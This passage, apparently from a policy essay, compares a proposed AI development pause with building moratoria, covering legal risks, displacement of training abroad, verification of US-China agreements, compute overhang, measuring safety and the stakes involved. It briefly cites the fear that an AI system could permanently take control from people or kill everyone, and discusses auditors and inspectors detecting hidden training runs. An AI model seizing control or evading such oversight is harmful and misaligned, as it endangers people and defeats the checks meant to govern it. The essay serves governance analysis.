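| Free speech | Any pause on training | Low, but uncertain | Partly, by limiting computation and leaving publication alone |

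If a court found the superintelligence ban too vague, it could strike down the ban and leave the pause in force, since the two are defined separately. A free speech ruling could do more damage. If the Supreme Court held that companies have a constitutional right to train models, Congress could not fix this with a clearer law and would have to show that the danger justified the restriction.

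## Where does the comparison between land and AI fail?

An AI pause would be harder to run than a building moratorium because AI development, unlike land, can move abroad, and the technology can keep improving during the pause. The problem behind an AI pause is also harder to measure than those behind building moratoria, which engineers can often measure. However, only a few companies train the most capable models, which would make a pause easier to run. The stakes may also be much higher than with land, which could justify a longer pause but could also make the delay more harmful.

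### Building that moves to the next town

When a town restricts building, some of it moves to nearby towns. *The Effects of Local Growth Controls on Regional Housing Production* (Levine, 1999) used two surveys of 490 Californian cities and counties to study growth controls adopted between 1979 and 1988. It found that the controls displaced a significant amount of housing construction in the 1980s, especially rental housing. *Growth Management Revisited* (Landis, Deng and Reilly, 2002) reports Levine's estimate that a third of the rental housing built in California that decade had moved from a community with controls to one without.

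Landis and colleagues found a smaller effect. They took nearly two million one-hectare sites in and around the San Francisco Bay Area that were undeveloped in 1988 and checked which ones builders had developed by 1998. Builders were slightly more likely to develop a site if it was next to a city that capped new housing or drew a boundary around its growth. A site's distance from a freeway mattered about 14 times as much.

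These studies mainly cover lasting controls. Temporary moratoria may displace less development, because a builder who expects a freeze to end in six months has little reason to buy land elsewhere. Landis and colleagues cite a national study by Pendall that found no effect of temporary moratoria on rental construction.

Singapore's pause on data centres is a closer comparison. The government stopped new ones in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and lifted the moratorium in 2022. Operators turned to Johor, the Malaysian state next door, which had plenty of land and cheaper power, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024). By February 2024, Johor had more than 1,500 megawatts of capacity running, under construction or planned, most of it added in the previous three years (DC Byte, 2024). The moratorium probably doesn't explain all of this growth, which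 continued after Singapore lifted it. By mid-2025 Johor had approved more than S$53 billion of investment, according to Kontinentalist's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*.

AI training can move much farther than housing. A family that can't find a home in one town still needs to live near work, but a company can train a model anywhere with enough chips and electricity. Moving to avoid a short pause might not be worthwhile, but moving to avoid an open-ended one probably would be.

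### Rival countries

Even if no American company moved abroad, foreign companies could keep working. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. On that estimate, the United States could pause alone for up to about a year without losing its lead, but a longer pause would need China's agreement.

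Such an agreement might become harder to keep over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. If one country cheats, the other needs enough time to notice and respond. But the more chips the cheater has, the faster it can catch up with the most capable existing models. In the model, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years.

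The countries therefore need more and more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to sign. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's figures are illustrative, and he took the 12-month starting point from the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent evidence for it. But building moratoria don't have the problem he describes, because an inspector can spot an illegal house as easily in the fifth year as in the first.

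The usual reply is that chips and data centres are physical and few places have enough of them to train the most capable models. Brookings doubted this in 2023, arguing that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower because computing power is easy to obtain and has endless lawful uses. That is a good objection to a ban on small models, but a weaker one to a pause on only the largest training runs, which need huge buildings full of specialised chips.

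Vermeer (2024) finds in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that effective controls on technology have mostly focused on physical assets. He thinks a system like the one for nuclear technology could suit AI if AI remains expensive to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. The nuclear system has done better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up.

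Inspectors would still have to find data centres that a country had not declared, and to look for smaller ones as training became more efficient. Both problems would grow during a long pause.

### Progress stored up during a pause

Land and building methods hardly change during a development freeze, though demand for houses may build up. Chips and algorithms could improve a great deal during an AI pause. If companies' computing power kept doubling every six months, they would have about 40 times as much after 32 months, the length of the Tahoe freeze. Once the pause ended, they might make several years' progress very quickly. The AI Futures Project supports slowing AI development but warns that unused computing power could cause such a jump if an international agreement collapsed.

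A second paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows that a jump would not necessarily make a pause harmful. Gan separates the danger of using a powerful model, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how much stronger it is. In his scenario, companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way.

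A 12-month pause at the start of that period lowers the chance by about five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing about safety. The companies wait while their models are still fairly weak. When they restart, they have more computing power, so they spend less time in each of the more dangerous stages. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because companies are already using dangerous models while they wait.

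This result depends on Gan's assumption that companies can make the same improvements twice as fast without increasing the total danger. People who worry about a jump would reject that assumption, because faster progress leaves less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more steeply than speed, catching up after a pause could add risk.

It is also uncertain how much progress would build up during a pause. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. In its model, progress on algorithms is proportional to research computing power raised to the power 0.45. If a pause cut that computing power by 90 per cent and research labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 35 per cent of its earlier rate.

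The two Sanders bills would let different things build up. Companies could keep improving algorithms in existing data centres under the data centre bill, and keep buying chips for later under the superintelligence bill.

Legislators could reduce the jump by ending a pause gradually. Petaluma similarly followed its 1971 freeze with a yearly limit on new homes. In Gan's scenario, a company has four times as much computing power after a one-year pause. If the law let it use only an eighth of that for research, instead of its usual half, it would advance at the speed it would have had without the pause. The rest could go to safety research or customers. Stored-up progress makes an AI pause harder to end than a building moratorium, but careful drafting could make ending it much easier.

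### How would anyone know that a pause had done its work?

Engineers could measure the progress of Maryland's sewer works, but nobody has a comparable measure for AI safety.

Even capability, which should be easier to measure, has no agreed scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure works like the Celsius scale, on which each degree represents the same change in temperature. Tests also become too easy. Companies have used low scores to show that their models were not yet dangerous, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how newer models are reaching the maximum scores on those tests.

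In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on "loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This is a little like Ramapo's rule tying new housing to sewers and roads. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but warned that using loss has drawbacks. For example, loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

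Outside assessors have trouble too. Anthropic gave METR unusually close access so it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't easily check METR's conclusions.

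Without a measure of safety, nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk from AI, so it is hard to say how long a pause should last. Gan considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying AI by more than a year. If safety research is half as productive as in his main scenario, no policy can meet both goals.

A work plan, like those that Washington State and Oregon require for some building moratoria, could still set tasks that officials are able to check. Several proposals contain suitable material:

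- Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.
- The AI Futures Project wants the government to arrange for auditors to work inside the companies, and to test a rule that 5 to 20 per cent of computing power must go to published safety research.
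- The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.
- *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that developers present a "safety case", an argument that a system is safe, before each new stage of development.

A legislature could combine these into a plan such as this one:

| Task | Sign that it is finished |
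|---|---|
| Define which systems the pause covers | Independent testers classify the same models in the same way |
| Place auditors in the companies | Auditors can see internal models and publish their findings |
| Track computing power | Auditors can account for how each company uses its chips |
| Prepare international verification | Inspectors detect hidden training runs in trials |
| Set a standard for safety cases | The regulator has published the standard and tried it on existing models |

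The first task alone could take years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The regulator would also need enough staff. Under one proposal the institute examined, the government would have to test models before release, but developers could release a model anyway if the testers missed their deadline.

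Officials could finish every task in the table and still not know whether the next model was safe, but they would have a way to judge each model as it arrived. A legislature could reasonably end a general pause at that point, since a pause that lasted until advanced AI was proven safe might never end.

### What a mistake would cost

A town that wrongly approves a subdivision may have to live with traffic, flooding or an ugly hillside for decades. The harm is mostly local, and the town can often repair some of it. Supporters of an AI pause fear that a wrongly approved AI system could permanently take control from people or kill everyone. The AI Futures Project argues that regulators therefore have to assess the danger in advance, since they couldn't learn from such a failure.

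The group's example of a possible limit is a 1 per cent monthly risk from each company, which it admits is extremely high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group's example is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash.

Stakes this high could justify a long pause. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a one-year pause delayed this benefit by a year, the pause would lead to six million more deaths. If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, the required reduction would be only 0.75 points.

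Opponents can accept this arithmetic and still reject a pause if they think it would not reduce the risk. Amodei argues that the danger depends heavily on how carefully companies build AI, and that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. If so, a pause could delay that defence along with the danger. A pause would also cause harms other than deaths. Brookings lists delays to better medical diagnosis, climate modelling, education and legal help.

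*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) proposes leaving AI mostly to the courts, which can make companies pay for harm after it happens. It also proposes that any new statute expire unless lawmakers renew it on the basis of evidence. Lawsuits are a sensible remedy for a defamatory chatbot or a crashed car, but they would be no use after an irreversible catastrophe.

The argument from high stakes also provides no test for when a pause should end. If the possible harm is large enough, even a small remaining doubt is always a reason to wait another year. Such doubts helped turn New York's fracking pause into a ban. High stakes are therefore a better reason to start a pause, or to make it fairly long, than to leave its length open.

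### Other histories that might be better guides

We can learn little from building moratoria about restraint between rival countries. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects cases in which governments or inventors delayed or abandoned a technology, including some that looked strategically valuable. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

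Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons countries built and forget the ones that were never built. His list can't show how often restraint succeeds, since he looked for cases where it happened. He also accepts that some projects ended because they seemed too expensive or unlikely to work, so those cases are weak evidence of whether a country would give up something useful.

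Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it earned anything, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were weak or absent for AI in 2022. The first, a long wait for revenue, is even weaker now that companies earn billions of dollars from each generation of models.

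Nuclear arms control is probably the best guide for an agreement between the United States and China, because it shows how rivals can check each other's physical equipment. Genetic engineering may be more useful for a pause led by researchers, because biologists in the 1970s suspended some of their own experiments until they had agreed on safety guidelines. Vermeer suggests that the way governments and scientists have managed genetic engineering could suit AI that is both dangerous and widely accessible. But no large industry depended on the biologists' work in the 1970s. Building moratoria better show what happens when officials must write rules while businesses with a lot of money at stake wait.
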